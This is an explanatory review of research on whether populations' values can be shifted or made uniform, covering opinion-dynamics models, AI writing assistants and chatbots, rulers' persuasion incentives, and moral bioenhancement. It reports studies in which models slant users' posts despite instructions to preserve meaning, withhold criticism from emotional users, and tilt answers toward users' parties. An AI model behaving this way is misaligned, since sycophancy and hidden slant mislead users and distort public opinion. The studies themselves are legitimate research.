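People choose much of what influences them, including their friends, partners and news. A Democrat who mostly meets other Democrats will hear objections to any Republican message almost as soon as she hears the message. Group identity also saves effort. Someone who knows little about a farm bill may still know which side her party is on, and can give the same answer whenever somebody asks.

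Groups can also make a change last. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in public behaviour than in private opinion, and suggest that other people help to maintain it. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there and so has a reason to go back. In the follow-up, half of the data sets on religious behaviour favoured the updating model, compared with 16 per cent overall. Changes of party also lasted better than changes in how liberal or conservative people considered themselves, perhaps because people switch to the party that fits the outlook they already have. Switching would then change who they associate with more than what they value.

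Values also differ between whole countries in similar ways. Jackson and Medvedev note that people often prefer national or regional media even when foreign media are freely available, and that there is no clear evidence that watching foreign programmes leads people to accept foreign values. Religion, family customs and political history also pass from one generation to the next, so people in different countries encounter a new idea against different backgrounds.

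### Countries grew further apart

Many social scientists once expected trade, travel and mass communication to make the world's values more alike. Jackson and Medvedev tested this using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They calculated each country's average on 40 questions about values and measured the spread of those averages with the standard deviation.

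Countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The gaps widened most on questions about individual freedom and obedience:

| Question | Increase in the spread between countries |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | 42% |

Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

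Wealth may be part of the reason. Rich Western countries became more tolerant as they grew richer, while many non-Western countries grew richer without changing nearly as much. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that some of these countries used their new wealth and influence to affirm their own traditions, but they say their data can't establish this. Values also converged within regions, and the distance between two countries became a better predictor of how similar their values were.

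Average values shifted even as the differences between countries grew. *Cultures and Persons* describes research in which emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, rose in almost every country studied, but fastest in knowledge economies. Jackson and Medvedev found these values roughly stable in Asia and Africa. The two accounts differ on how widespread the rise was, but in both, some countries changed much faster than others.

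The study suggests that four decades of better communication weren't enough to make national values converge. It doesn't show that communication technology drove countries apart, because it compares countries over time without isolating the effect of television or the internet. The timing doesn't fit a simple causal explanation either. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant further change in the 2010s, when smartphones and social media spread across the world.

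Although values diverged between countries, Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within them, which rose in some countries and fell in others. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Ghana, for example, each moved towards a different consensus.

### What happens when everyone hears the same message

Mathematical models help to show when differences should last. One of the best known comes from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. In a simple form, with one message that reaches everyone, it is:

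view = *s* × common message + (1 − *s*) × personal anchor

The anchor is what the person would think without the message, whether because of genes, upbringing, friends or habit. The person's susceptibility, *s*, ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the message to 1 for someone who fully adopts it.

The views of the ten people from the first section had a mean of 50 and an SD of 20. If the message's position is 100 and *s* is 0.3 for everyone, the person at 10 moves to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, and the person at 90 moves to 93. The mean rises from 50 to 65. Every gap between two people shrinks by 30 per cent, so the SD falls from 20 to 14. When the message stops, people return to their anchors, so the mean returns to 50 and the SD to 20.

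The result is very different if the anchors change. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the model in which each person's anchor for a new discussion is the view they held at the end of the last one. If the ten people did this, the SD would fall from 20 to 14 after one round, to 9.8 after two, and to below 1 after ten.

Evidence from AI persuasion suggests that people's anchors move only a little. In the longest follow-up of a conversation with an AI, 1.9 points of the original 12.9-point shift (15 per cent) remained after about ten months. If each round of the common message moved people's anchors by 15 per cent of the change in their views, ten rounds would reduce the SD from 20 to about 12.6. Even that reduction assumes that everyone hears every round and nobody hears the other side.

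People also differ in susceptibility, so the same message can create disagreement between people who previously agreed. Suppose two people both start at 50 and hear the same argument for 100. If one has an *s* of 0.6 and the other ignores the argument, they end up at 80 and 50. Countries may have diverged in a similar way, if the same growth in wealth affected values strongly in some places and hardly at all in others.

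### What happens when people listen to each other

In the full Friedkin-Johnsen model, people hear one another as well. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets it out as a process that repeats:

new view = (1 − θ) × average of the views heard + θ × starting view

Here θ (theta) is stubbornness, the opposite of susceptibility. The average can weight some people more than others, and it usually includes the person's own current view.

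If nobody is stubborn, θ is 0 for everyone and the formula becomes an older model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people keep averaging their views with those of others. Suppose Ann is at 20 and Ben is at 80, and each gives 75 per cent of the weight to their own view and 25 per cent to the other's. After one round they are at 35 and 65, and after two at 42.5 and 57.5. The gap halves each round as both approach 50. People in a large population also move towards a single view, as long as everyone is connected, directly or through others, and the averaging doesn't fall into a repeating cycle.

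If Ann and Ben each have a θ of 0.5, they move closer but never agree, settling at 30 and 70 however long they talk. At those values, Ann hears an average of 40 (75 per cent of her own 30 plus 25 per cent of Ben's 70), and halfway between that and her starting point of 20 is 30 again.

In DeGroot's model, consensus requires only that at least one person's view eventually reaches everyone else, according to *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020). If that person is a broadcaster who never listens to anyone, the whole population ends up with the broadcaster's view. Four decades of one-party rule in East Germany did not produce that kind of uniformity. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fits such cases better. Experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported it, as *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes, but they are far from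 a test on a whole country.

According to the tutorial, a person's anchor need not be an initial opinion and may also come from the media. Someone who wants a lasting effect would therefore do better to change what people take for granted than to win arguments with them. Something similar seems to have happened with same-sex relationships, where there were lasting changes in the law, in political leadership and in whom people knew in everyday life.

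### Resisting change, or only resisting uniformity

These sources of difference put different obstacles in a steerer's way.

| Source of difference | Can the average move? | Why people would still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Yes, as height did | People respond differently to the same surroundings |
| Settled dispositions | Usually slowly, through new generations | Each generation keeps views from its own youth |
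| Chosen friends and news | With difficulty, unless the group moves too | People hear different messages |
| National culture | Yes, in many countries | The same development has different effects in different places |

Only the factors in the two middle rows are much of an obstacle to shifting average values, and both can be overcome. Adults with settled values can change them when a subject becomes prominent and their surroundings change with it. Groups normally keep their members' views stable, but when a group changes its position, its members can change theirs too. Heredity and national culture do little to prevent a shift in the average, but they make it unlikely that everyone will move by the same amount.

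Schools can reach people before their dispositions settle, but changing a whole population this way takes decades. Suppose a new curriculum shifts the values of every class of school leavers by 0.2 SD, the upper end of what the Chinese textbooks achieved, and adults live from 18 to 78 without changing their minds. After ten years, a sixth of adults have used the new books, and the national average has moved by about 0.03 SD. The full 0.2 SD shift takes 60 years. Until then, the reform adds to disagreement in the population, because people who left school before it hold different values on average from those who left after it.

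## Does cheaper persuasion make opinion more uniform or more divided?

A persuasive message can shift the opinions of a whole population and leave its members disagreeing as much as before. Whether AI makes people's opinions more alike therefore depends on who hears which message and whether groups respond to it differently, as well as on how much persuasion costs.

### Groups usually move in the same direction

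In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) examined many randomised experiments and found that arguments moved Republicans and Democrats, young and old, and men and women in the same direction and by similar amounts. He found no case of an argument backfiring. Many political psychologists used to expect this because they thought people defend the conclusions they already hold, so a good argument for gun control could make its opponents more opposed. A newspaper column or a video typically moved people about 5 percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations (SD), in the direction of the argument. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remained.

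Movement of this kind does not reduce disagreement. In April 1998, for example, 70 per cent of Republicans and 32 per cent of Democrats believed that President Bill Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky. By the end of July both figures had risen by 14 points, to 84 and 46 per cent, so millions of people had changed their minds but the gap between the parties was still 38 points.

Groups that always move in parallel never converge. The political scientist Diana Mutz raised this problem in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book by five of its readers.

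### Where the pattern breaks down

Even when a message moves both parties in the same direction by similar amounts, the gap between them can grow. In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a column by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the column moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Republicans were already more than a point more favourable, so the column widened the gap by about 0.6 points. The increase was the same size ten days later. Among 518 policy professionals, the two parties' responses were too close to tell apart.

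The senator's name may explain some of the difference, because it told readers which party was behind the proposal. Coppock calls such information a "group cue" and excludes it from his claim. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually come to favour it more and Democratic voters less. John Sides, another of the five readers, asked how often people come across persuasive messages without such cues, and noted that many real trends in American opinion are not parallel.

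The clearest example is abortion, on which Republicans and Democrats held almost identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved in opposite directions. Some of that divergence may come from people changing party to match their views on abortion. Support for gay marriage rose in all 25 demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked from 2001 to 2019, but the gap between the parties still grew by 12 points, because support rose by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans.

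It is unclear whether people treat an AI's arguments as coming from one side. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants' attitudes shifted by about 10 points after talking with a chatbot, whether they thought it was American or Chinese. But a chatbot with a reputation as conservative or liberal might well get a more divided response.

Persuasion can also narrow a gap if opponents move further than supporters, as they did in the British chatbot experiments.

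Andrew Little, a third reader, pointed out that the opinions of people who see different information may diverge over time, even if everyone responds to information in the same way. It therefore matters whether chatbots give everyone the same slant or give each person a different one.

### Many writers, few assistants

Opinion could become more uniform because huge numbers of people write with help from a few models. An assistant that leans toward one view will lean that way for everyone who uses it.

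*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People who used an AI assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as those writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

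Two later experiments had similar results. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The article warns that one biased model with enough users could sway a whole population. The survey came after the writing task, so it shows an immediate shift in the average, but not whether the shift lasted or whether participants came to differ less from one another.

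A model's leanings also don't always carry over into what people write with its help. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed findings, including a study in which people's stories kept their gender stereotypes even when the AI suggested words that went against them.

People may also publish opinions they don't quite hold. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults to correct an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their view on a political question. The participants edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. If the AI overstates someone's view, the overstated version will usually be the one others read.

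*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people respond to one another's AI-edited posts. The researchers had nine models from five families draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. All the models shifted posts in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism, and models from different families mostly shifted them in the same direction.

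Tsirtsis and colleagues then added an AI editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people keep averaging the views they hear with their own starting view. In the simplest version, the editor mixes each post with a position of its own:

published view = *m* × writer's view + (1 − *m*) × editor's position

The editor acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and who never changes position. Suppose the editor's position is 80, *m* is 0.9, and people start with an average view of 50. Editing raises a post written at 50 to 53. If everyone hears the average of all the edited posts and gives their own starting view a weight of 0.3, repeated contact eventually raises the population's average to about 55.7, nearly twice the rise from a single edit.

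In this simple case, the editor shifts people's views but doesn't make them more uniform. If the starting views have a standard deviation of 20, listening to one another reduces it to 6, with or without the editor. The editor does make the published posts more uniform than their writers' views, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

### Similar writing and similar values

Most of the evidence for homogenisation concerns text. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites research that found signs of AI editing in up to 17.5 per cent of computer science abstracts by early 2024 and a 28-fold excess of some characteristic AI words, such as "delves", in biomedical abstracts. It also cites evidence that people who write with AI produce less varied content as a group.

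*The convergence paradox* points out that a loss of variety is visible only across a collection of texts. In one study it discusses, individual texts became more creative with AI while the collection became less varied. A reader who saw only one of the texts would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Even style need not become completely uniform. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who keep adjusting their style towards a shared AI. If writers care only about matching the AI, their differences shrink towards zero. If each also has a preferred style, they end up between that style and the AI's, so some differences remain. Personalised AI models can preserve more of these differences. Writers in the theory also have a reason to conform too much, because each benefits from sounding clear and conventional while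 everyone else bears the loss of variety. This is a theory about style, and the researchers don't extend it to opinions.

The models also make similar choices about values. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit and made them choose between two options in each. All three consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. This may be partly because companies train their models on overlapping internet text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews evidence that the later training meant to make models safe and helpful narrows their output further.

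But Chen, Choi and colleagues studied only models' choices, not users. Rahman and colleagues studied users and found that three commercial chatbots briefly shifted people's values in the same direction, but didn't make those values, or the advice people wrote, detectably more alike. If this holds in larger samples, chatbots could shift a population's values in a shared direction while leaving them as varied as before.

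### One assistant can argue for either side

People also give their assistants instructions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 political proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a social media post, and generated 148,302 texts. Some prompts asked for a text supporting or opposing the proposal, and others didn't specify a side.

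When free to choose a side, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model. Grok differed from the other models most on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (fully against) to +2 (fully in favour), it averaged +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, compared with about 0 for the other five.

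When users specified a side, these differences nearly disappeared. The models wrote in favour 83 to 93 per cent of the time when asked to, and against 97 to 99 per cent when asked to do that. Two neighbours with opposite views could both use Claude to publish well-written posts against each other. Shared tools will make opinion uniform only to the extent that people use them without specifying a position.

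All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to distinguish from chance. The measure is also of little use for a model that usually writes balanced text, because the researchers coded every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal. A text at 0 is therefore always at least one point from every party, and nearest to whichever party takes the mildest positions. A further weakness is that another AI model classified all the texts, and the planned check by human coders is unfinished.

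The team used single prompts with no conversation history. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says a next step is to study chatbots that also have the user's history.

### Chatbots that lean towards the user

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested this a few weeks later, in the last days before the American midterm elections. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 people asked ChatGPT the same political questions from their own accounts. They asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repetition let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the usual variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI judges then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic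 side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

If Democrats and Republicans each received answers 0.10 SD closer to their own side, the answers the two groups received would be about 0.2 SD apart. The preliminary results don't show whether anyone's views changed, but they do show that an audit can find one average position for a chatbot whose users are receiving slightly different ones.

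Flattery could have a stronger effect than memory. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models withheld criticism from users who expressed emotion, even in cases they had criticized when judging independently. But there is little evidence that agreement makes people more extreme. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot, and their attitudes did not change on average. A neutral-sounding chatbot that adapted to the user's opinion "reinforced" existing views in 72.9 per cent of cases, but this figure includes people whose attitudes stayed the same.

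The larger effect of flattery may be to leave existing disagreements in place. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent for one that always agreed and 31 per cent for a balanced one. The groups were small, each with fewer than 35 people. Still, if people talk to an agreeable chatbot instead of arguing with colleagues, they will lose some of the contact that would have brought their views closer together.

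### Why a ruler might prefer an even split

So far the slant has mostly been a by-product of how companies build and personalise their models. Kunievsky asks what rulers would do if they could choose the distribution of opinion.

In his model, a ruler chooses between two policies and needs majority support to carry out either. The ruler's preferred policy depends on circumstances, which may change. The ruler can pay to move public support at a convex cost, meaning one that rises faster than the distance moved. With the simplest such cost, *kx*², moving support 20 points costs four times as much as moving it 10.

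Suppose that getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a ruler. The ruler would then move opinion by at most 1/√*k*, the distance at which the cost also reaches 1. At *k* = 25 this limit is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. At *k* = 4 it is 50 points, which is enough to turn a unanimous public into an even split.

In an example with *k* = 25, 60 per cent of the public support policy A. The ruler wants A today, so he or she doesn't need to persuade anyone now. But there is a 50 per cent chance that the ruler will want policy B in the next period. Reducing support for A from 60 to 50 per cent then would cost 0.25, so the expected future cost is 0.125. If the ruler instead reduces support to 56.7 per cent now, that costs 0.028, and the expected cost of reducing it to 50 per cent later is 0.056. The total is 0.083, a third less, because two small shifts in opinion cost less than one large shift.

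In Kunievsky's model, a single ruler weakens support for a policy that both the ruler and the public currently favour, so that a later change of course will take less persuasion. Kunievsky proves that this ruler never moves opinion away from an even split. Cheaper persuasion makes the ruler move opinion towards an even split faster.

### Two rivals can prefer a solid majority

A ruler with a rival has less reason to want an evenly split public, because the rival can easily move it too. In the two-party version of the model, the rulers take turns and always want opposite policies. The current ruler may therefore want a majority so large that the next one won't find it worthwhile to overturn.

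The table continues the same example, with 60 per cent support for A. The first ruler gets a payoff of 1 now because A already has a majority. In the next period, the first ruler gets nothing if the rival can afford to overturn that majority. If the majority is too large to overturn, policy A stays, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the first ruler will still want it.

| | *k* = 25 | *k* = 4 |
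|---|---|---|
| Distance the rival can afford to move opinion | 20 points | 50 points |
| Majority needed to stop the rival | 70% | 100% |
| Cost of building it from 60% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Total benefit if the ruler does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Total benefit if the ruler builds that majority | 1.25 | 0.86 |

When persuasion is expensive, the ruler does better by strengthening the majority, which makes the public more united. When it is cheap, only unanimity would stop the rival, and achieving it costs more than it is worth. Similarly, in Kunievsky's simulations over a longer period, expensive persuasion can preserve large majorities, while very cheap persuasion brings back the movement towards an even split because neither side can keep the other from reversing its gains.

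### How realistic is the model?

Kunievsky measures polarisation as distance from unanimity, so a 50–50 split is the maximum. Other researchers use the word quite differently. If half the population rates a policy at 49 out of 100 and the other half at 51, support is evenly split even though everyone nearly agrees. A ruler who wanted flexibility would be happy with such a public. The model therefore predicts close majorities but not necessarily hostile camps.

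The model also assumes that opinion stays where a ruler puts it until someone pays to move it again. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, only 15 per cent of the effect remained after about ten months. If the same proportion survived from one period to the next, the best early push in the 60 per cent example would shrink from 3.3 points to 0.7, because most of its effect would wear off before the ruler's future choice.

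The assumption of convex costs, meaning that each further shift in opinion costs more than the last, is partly plausible because people without firm views are easiest to persuade and a chatbot that argues more often is easier to catch. But a company with millions of users pays almost nothing extra to slant answers for all of them, at least until users notice. The assumed cost also depends only on how far opinion moves, although past campaigns worked better in directions people already leaned.

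The result in the single-ruler case depends mostly on uncertainty about the future. A movement that has wanted the same policy for decades has no reason to weaken its own majority. The German and Chinese governments that used schools to shape opinion wanted agreement with an official view, not a public they could tip either way. They weren't democracies, so they don't test the model directly, but they are a reminder that rulers often have fixed aims.

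Finally, only the ruler in power persuades anyone. In real politics both sides campaign at once, which the model leaves out.

### When rival persuaders cancel out

Take the same ten people as before, whose views of a policy have a mean of 50 and an SD of 20. Suppose each persuader can move a listener by 10 points and opposing effects simply add up.

| Who hears what | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader reaches everyone | 60 | 20 |
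| Two equal rivals both reach everyone | 50 | 20 |
| Each rival reaches half, regardless of their views | 50 | 22.4 |
| Each rival reaches only the half that already agrees | 50 | 28.4 |

In all three cases with two rivals, competition keeps the average opinion stable, but it leaves individual views unchanged only if everyone hears both sides. Where people choose a chatbot or news source that suits them, or a feed chooses for them, equal competition can greatly increase disagreement without changing the average. The Princeton audit suggests that ChatGPT's memory currently pushes only slightly in that direction.

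Some evidence suggests that opposing messages cancel each other out. Jamie Druckman, who also took part in the discussion with Coppock and colleagues, reported that the effects of correcting people's mistaken beliefs about the other party disappear when people encounter competing information. Fox News also had less influence in towns with more cable channels.

Rival campaigns cancel each other out only if they are about equally persuasive and reach the same people. With AI, a small campaign can now produce arguments as good as a large one's, but AI does much less to help it reach the same people. Recruiting strangers to talk to a chatbot costs dollars per person, while the owner of a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. As arguments become cheaper to produce, a campaign's advantage depends more on control of the audience.

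Having several companies isn't enough either if their models lean the same way. Someone who switches between the four similar models in the Swedish study will mostly get the same default positions, so switching won't offset a bias the models share. Grok shows that an owner can break this pattern. Moa Johansson, one of the Chalmers researchers, sees more of Elon Musk's political views in Grok's texts, and notes that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to those views. Several such owners would produce more opposing messages, but users might also choose the models that match their politics.

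A company that controls an AI feature can slant its explanations with a very small change to its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions for a feature on X that has Grok explain posts. Grok supplied supporting context more often for posts against abortion rights than for posts in favour of them, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline from X. Users have to leave X to find a rival explanation.

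Competition would fail more completely if one company served most of a country's users, or if a government required every company to follow the same political guideline. Rival arguments would still exist, but few people would come across them where they read, write and ask questions.

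## Could biological intervention do what persuasion cannot?

The effect of a conversation with an AI mostly fades within months, and a new school curriculum takes about 60 years to reach every adult. A drug that acted directly on people's motives would avoid the need to persuade them or wait for a generation to grow up. Philosophers use the term "moral bioenhancement" for making people morally better with drugs, genetic changes or other biological means. They have debated it extensively, but there is little experimental evidence, and the results are mostly disappointing.

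### The case for changing human motives

Persson and Savulescu (2011), the idea's best-known advocates, suggest in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human moral psychology is adapted to the way humans lived for nearly all of history, in groups small enough for everyone to know each other and with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. But technology has since given a few states the means to destroy life on Earth, and may soon give many individuals the same power. Persson and Savulescu call an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever "Ultimate Harm".

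They add that harming people is easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many. The philosopher John Harris, their most persistent critic, replied that someone who stops a bomber saves as many people as the bomber would have killed. That's true, but the rescuer has to be in the right place when a threat arises, whereas the bomber can choose the time and place.

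Persson and Savulescu argue that teaching people what is right won't be enough, because people often know what they should do and don't do it. They want to strengthen two motives, altruism and a sense of justice. Both seem to have a biological basis, since identical twins resemble each other in them and women seem on average to be more altruistic than men. They also suggest making men in general more like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression.

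But a trait can be partly heritable even if no drug changes it. The claim that moral education has achieved little since Confucius and Socrates is also doubtful. Persson and Savulescu themselves quote Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, at the death rates of a typical tribal society. If Pinker is right, people became far less likely to die in war without any change in their biology. Persson and Savulescu answer that one outbreak of violence could now kill everyone. That is a good reason to worry about weapons, but it doesn't show that motives can change only through biology.

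Persson and Savulescu's most practical example is hormonal castration, which reduces paedophiles' sex drive and their risk of offending. This shows that a biological treatment can change what a person wants, but it works by weakening a whole drive, and Persson and Savulescu regard the loss of sexual enjoyment as a drawback. Nobody has an equivalent treatment for selfishness, and they concede that techniques of moral enhancement are "not imminent" and may come too late.

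### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's main objection is that a person who can't choose evil can't choose good either. Persson and Savulescu reply that a treatment that makes someone care more about others wouldn't take away her freedom, whichever of two views of free will is right. If people can be free even though their choices have causes, the treatment leaves her as free as a person who was born kind. If free choices have no biological causes, no drug could fully control them.

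In the second case, however, the treatment also can't guarantee that nobody will do something terrible, and the argument about Ultimate Harm seems to depend on such a guarantee. Harris (2016) makes this objection in *Moral Blindness*. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu had written of an enhancement large enough to "ensure" that nobody would misuse weapons of mass destruction, but Harris complains that by 2016 they were writing about improving people's motivation.

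Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine" would give a guarantee, but it is only a thought experiment. They defend it against Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). The machine is a computer that monitors every human mind. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes that person's mind without their noticing. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu argue that someone who happily stays in a room, unaware that the door is locked, stays there freely, and that a person who never wanted to kill anyone is in the same position.

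Harris imagines a government that secretly cancels your passport. He argues that you have lost something even if you never try to travel. Both sides could be right, since a person can freely stay home and still have lost the option to leave. They would then disagree only about what that option is worth. Persson and Savulescu think the freedom to commit an atrocity is worth almost nothing compared with the harm to the victims.

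Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that people lose freedom because whoever runs the machine has power over everyone else, even if the machine never intervenes. The dilemma about free will concerns what causes a choice, not who controls those causes, so it doesn't answer his objection.

Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine isn't moral enhancement, because it blocks actions without improving anyone's motives. *Enharrisment*, their last reply to Harris, argues that it might still be justified. These positions are consistent, but their case now relies on two interventions with different weaknesses. The machine could stop even the last would-be mass murderer, but it will probably never exist. A drug that strengthens altruism is at least conceivable, but it might make millions of people a little kinder without affecting that would-be murderer.

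### Compulsory, and perhaps secret

The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer for it. Persson and Savulescu therefore wrote in 2008 that a safe treatment should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in Gibson 2020, *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*). They retreated from this in later work. Vojin Rakić argued that compulsion would destroy the free will that makes human life distinctive, and would itself be a kind of Ultimate Harm. He prefers a voluntary programme that the state encourages people to join.

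Gibson looks to herd immunity for a middle way. If each infected person would infect three others, a disease stops spreading once about two thirds of people are immune (1 − 1/3). Bad behaviour also spreads from person to person, so a voluntary treatment might reduce it even among people who refuse. This could plausibly work for bribery or bullying. It would be much less useful against the people the argument for compulsion was about, who need no encouragement from others.

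By contrast, Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement must be compulsory, governments should also keep it secret. People can't dodge a treatment they don't know about, and they don't suffer from knowing that the state has overridden their wishes. *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* also argues that an open programme wouldn't work, because people who know someone is manipulating their moral judgement will resist. On autonomy, Crutchfield argues that all our mental states have outside causes, and that a desire can still be authentic, as when a shopper wants a watermelon after seeing a display of them.

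Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that the case for secrecy depends on how much risk it removes. By the summer of 2021, only about 3 per cent of people in the UK had refused a Covid-19 vaccine. Disguising it as a flu vaccine would have reached those people, but it would have severely damaged public trust if anyone had found out. Secrecy also prevents people from objecting to a programme.

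A secret programme's mistakes would also be unusually hard to discover, because patients who don't know they are taking a drug can't report its side effects, and doctors can't connect those effects with it. And a 2014 post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics points out that the programme's designers would be unenhanced people, with the moral faults that supposedly make it necessary.

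Most of this debate takes an effective treatment for granted. Gibson openly assumes one, along with a consensus about what counts as good.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, looked for years like the best candidate. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues had male students inhale either oxytocin or a placebo and play the "trust game", in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Investors who had taken oxytocin sent 17 per cent more on average. Each group had only 29 investors, and the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

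By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the finding that oxytocin increases trust, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2022 review. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat an experiment that had found one of the largest effects in the field. The experiment measured trust by how securely people sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. Both attempts ruled out a large effect, though not a small one.

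Ernst Fehr, who was senior author on the 2005 study, then joined a large replication with a plan registered in advance. *Oxytocin and Trust*, the team's own account, describes how some participants stayed in private cubicles throughout, while others first sat around a table in groups of eight. In 2020 the team concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Kroll, Schruers and colleagues later combined data from that study with their own 211 participants and reported that there was no meaningful effect.

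In the 2020 data, oxytocin seemed to increase trust among distrustful men who never met the other players. Patterns found by searching through data are often due to chance, so the researchers tested this one separately. *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, published by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues in August 2026, reports that oxytocin raised trusting behaviour by about 15 per cent in 359 newly recruited distrustful men. The increase was 16.9 per cent when 219 similar people from the earlier work were included.

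This is the best evidence so far that a drug can shift a social disposition in a predictable direction. If only distrustful people respond, the drug would narrow the spread of trust as well as raise the average. But the effect is modest, since a man who would have sent 4 units of money would send about 4.6. The study tested one dose in an anonymous game, and the University of Zurich notes that the researchers deliberately left out women. More trust also isn't always a moral improvement, because an investor who trusts a cheat loses more money.

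Oxytocin may also make people favour their own group over outsiders. In experiments that De Dreu and colleagues published in 2010 and 2011, it made Dutch men more cooperative towards their own group. In moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, men who had taken it were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with a German or Arab name. These were small studies from the same period as the trust results that later failed to replicate, so they could be wrong too. If they are right, oxytocin strengthens the loyalty to small groups that Persson and Savulescu see as the problem.

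### Serotonin drugs

In a 2010 experiment, Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the activity of the brain chemical serotonin, and asked them about dilemmas such as killing one person to save five. The drug made them more likely to reject the harmful act when the harm was vivid and personal. It also made them less likely to turn down unfair offers in a bargaining game, where refusing an offer costs the other player money.

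Those two results complicate the hope that one pill could increase both altruism and justice. Volunteers became less willing to hurt people, including people who had treated them unfairly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one cares about punishing unfairness. The volunteers whose choices changed most were already high in empathy.

In 2015, Crockett and colleagues measured harm aversion by how much money people would give up to prevent electric shocks. Volunteers could earn more by letting themselves or a stranger receive extra shocks. Those who took a placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. Those who took citalopram gave up about 60p and 73p. The drug made people put a higher value on avoiding pain for themselves as well as for others, so it didn't specifically make them more altruistic.

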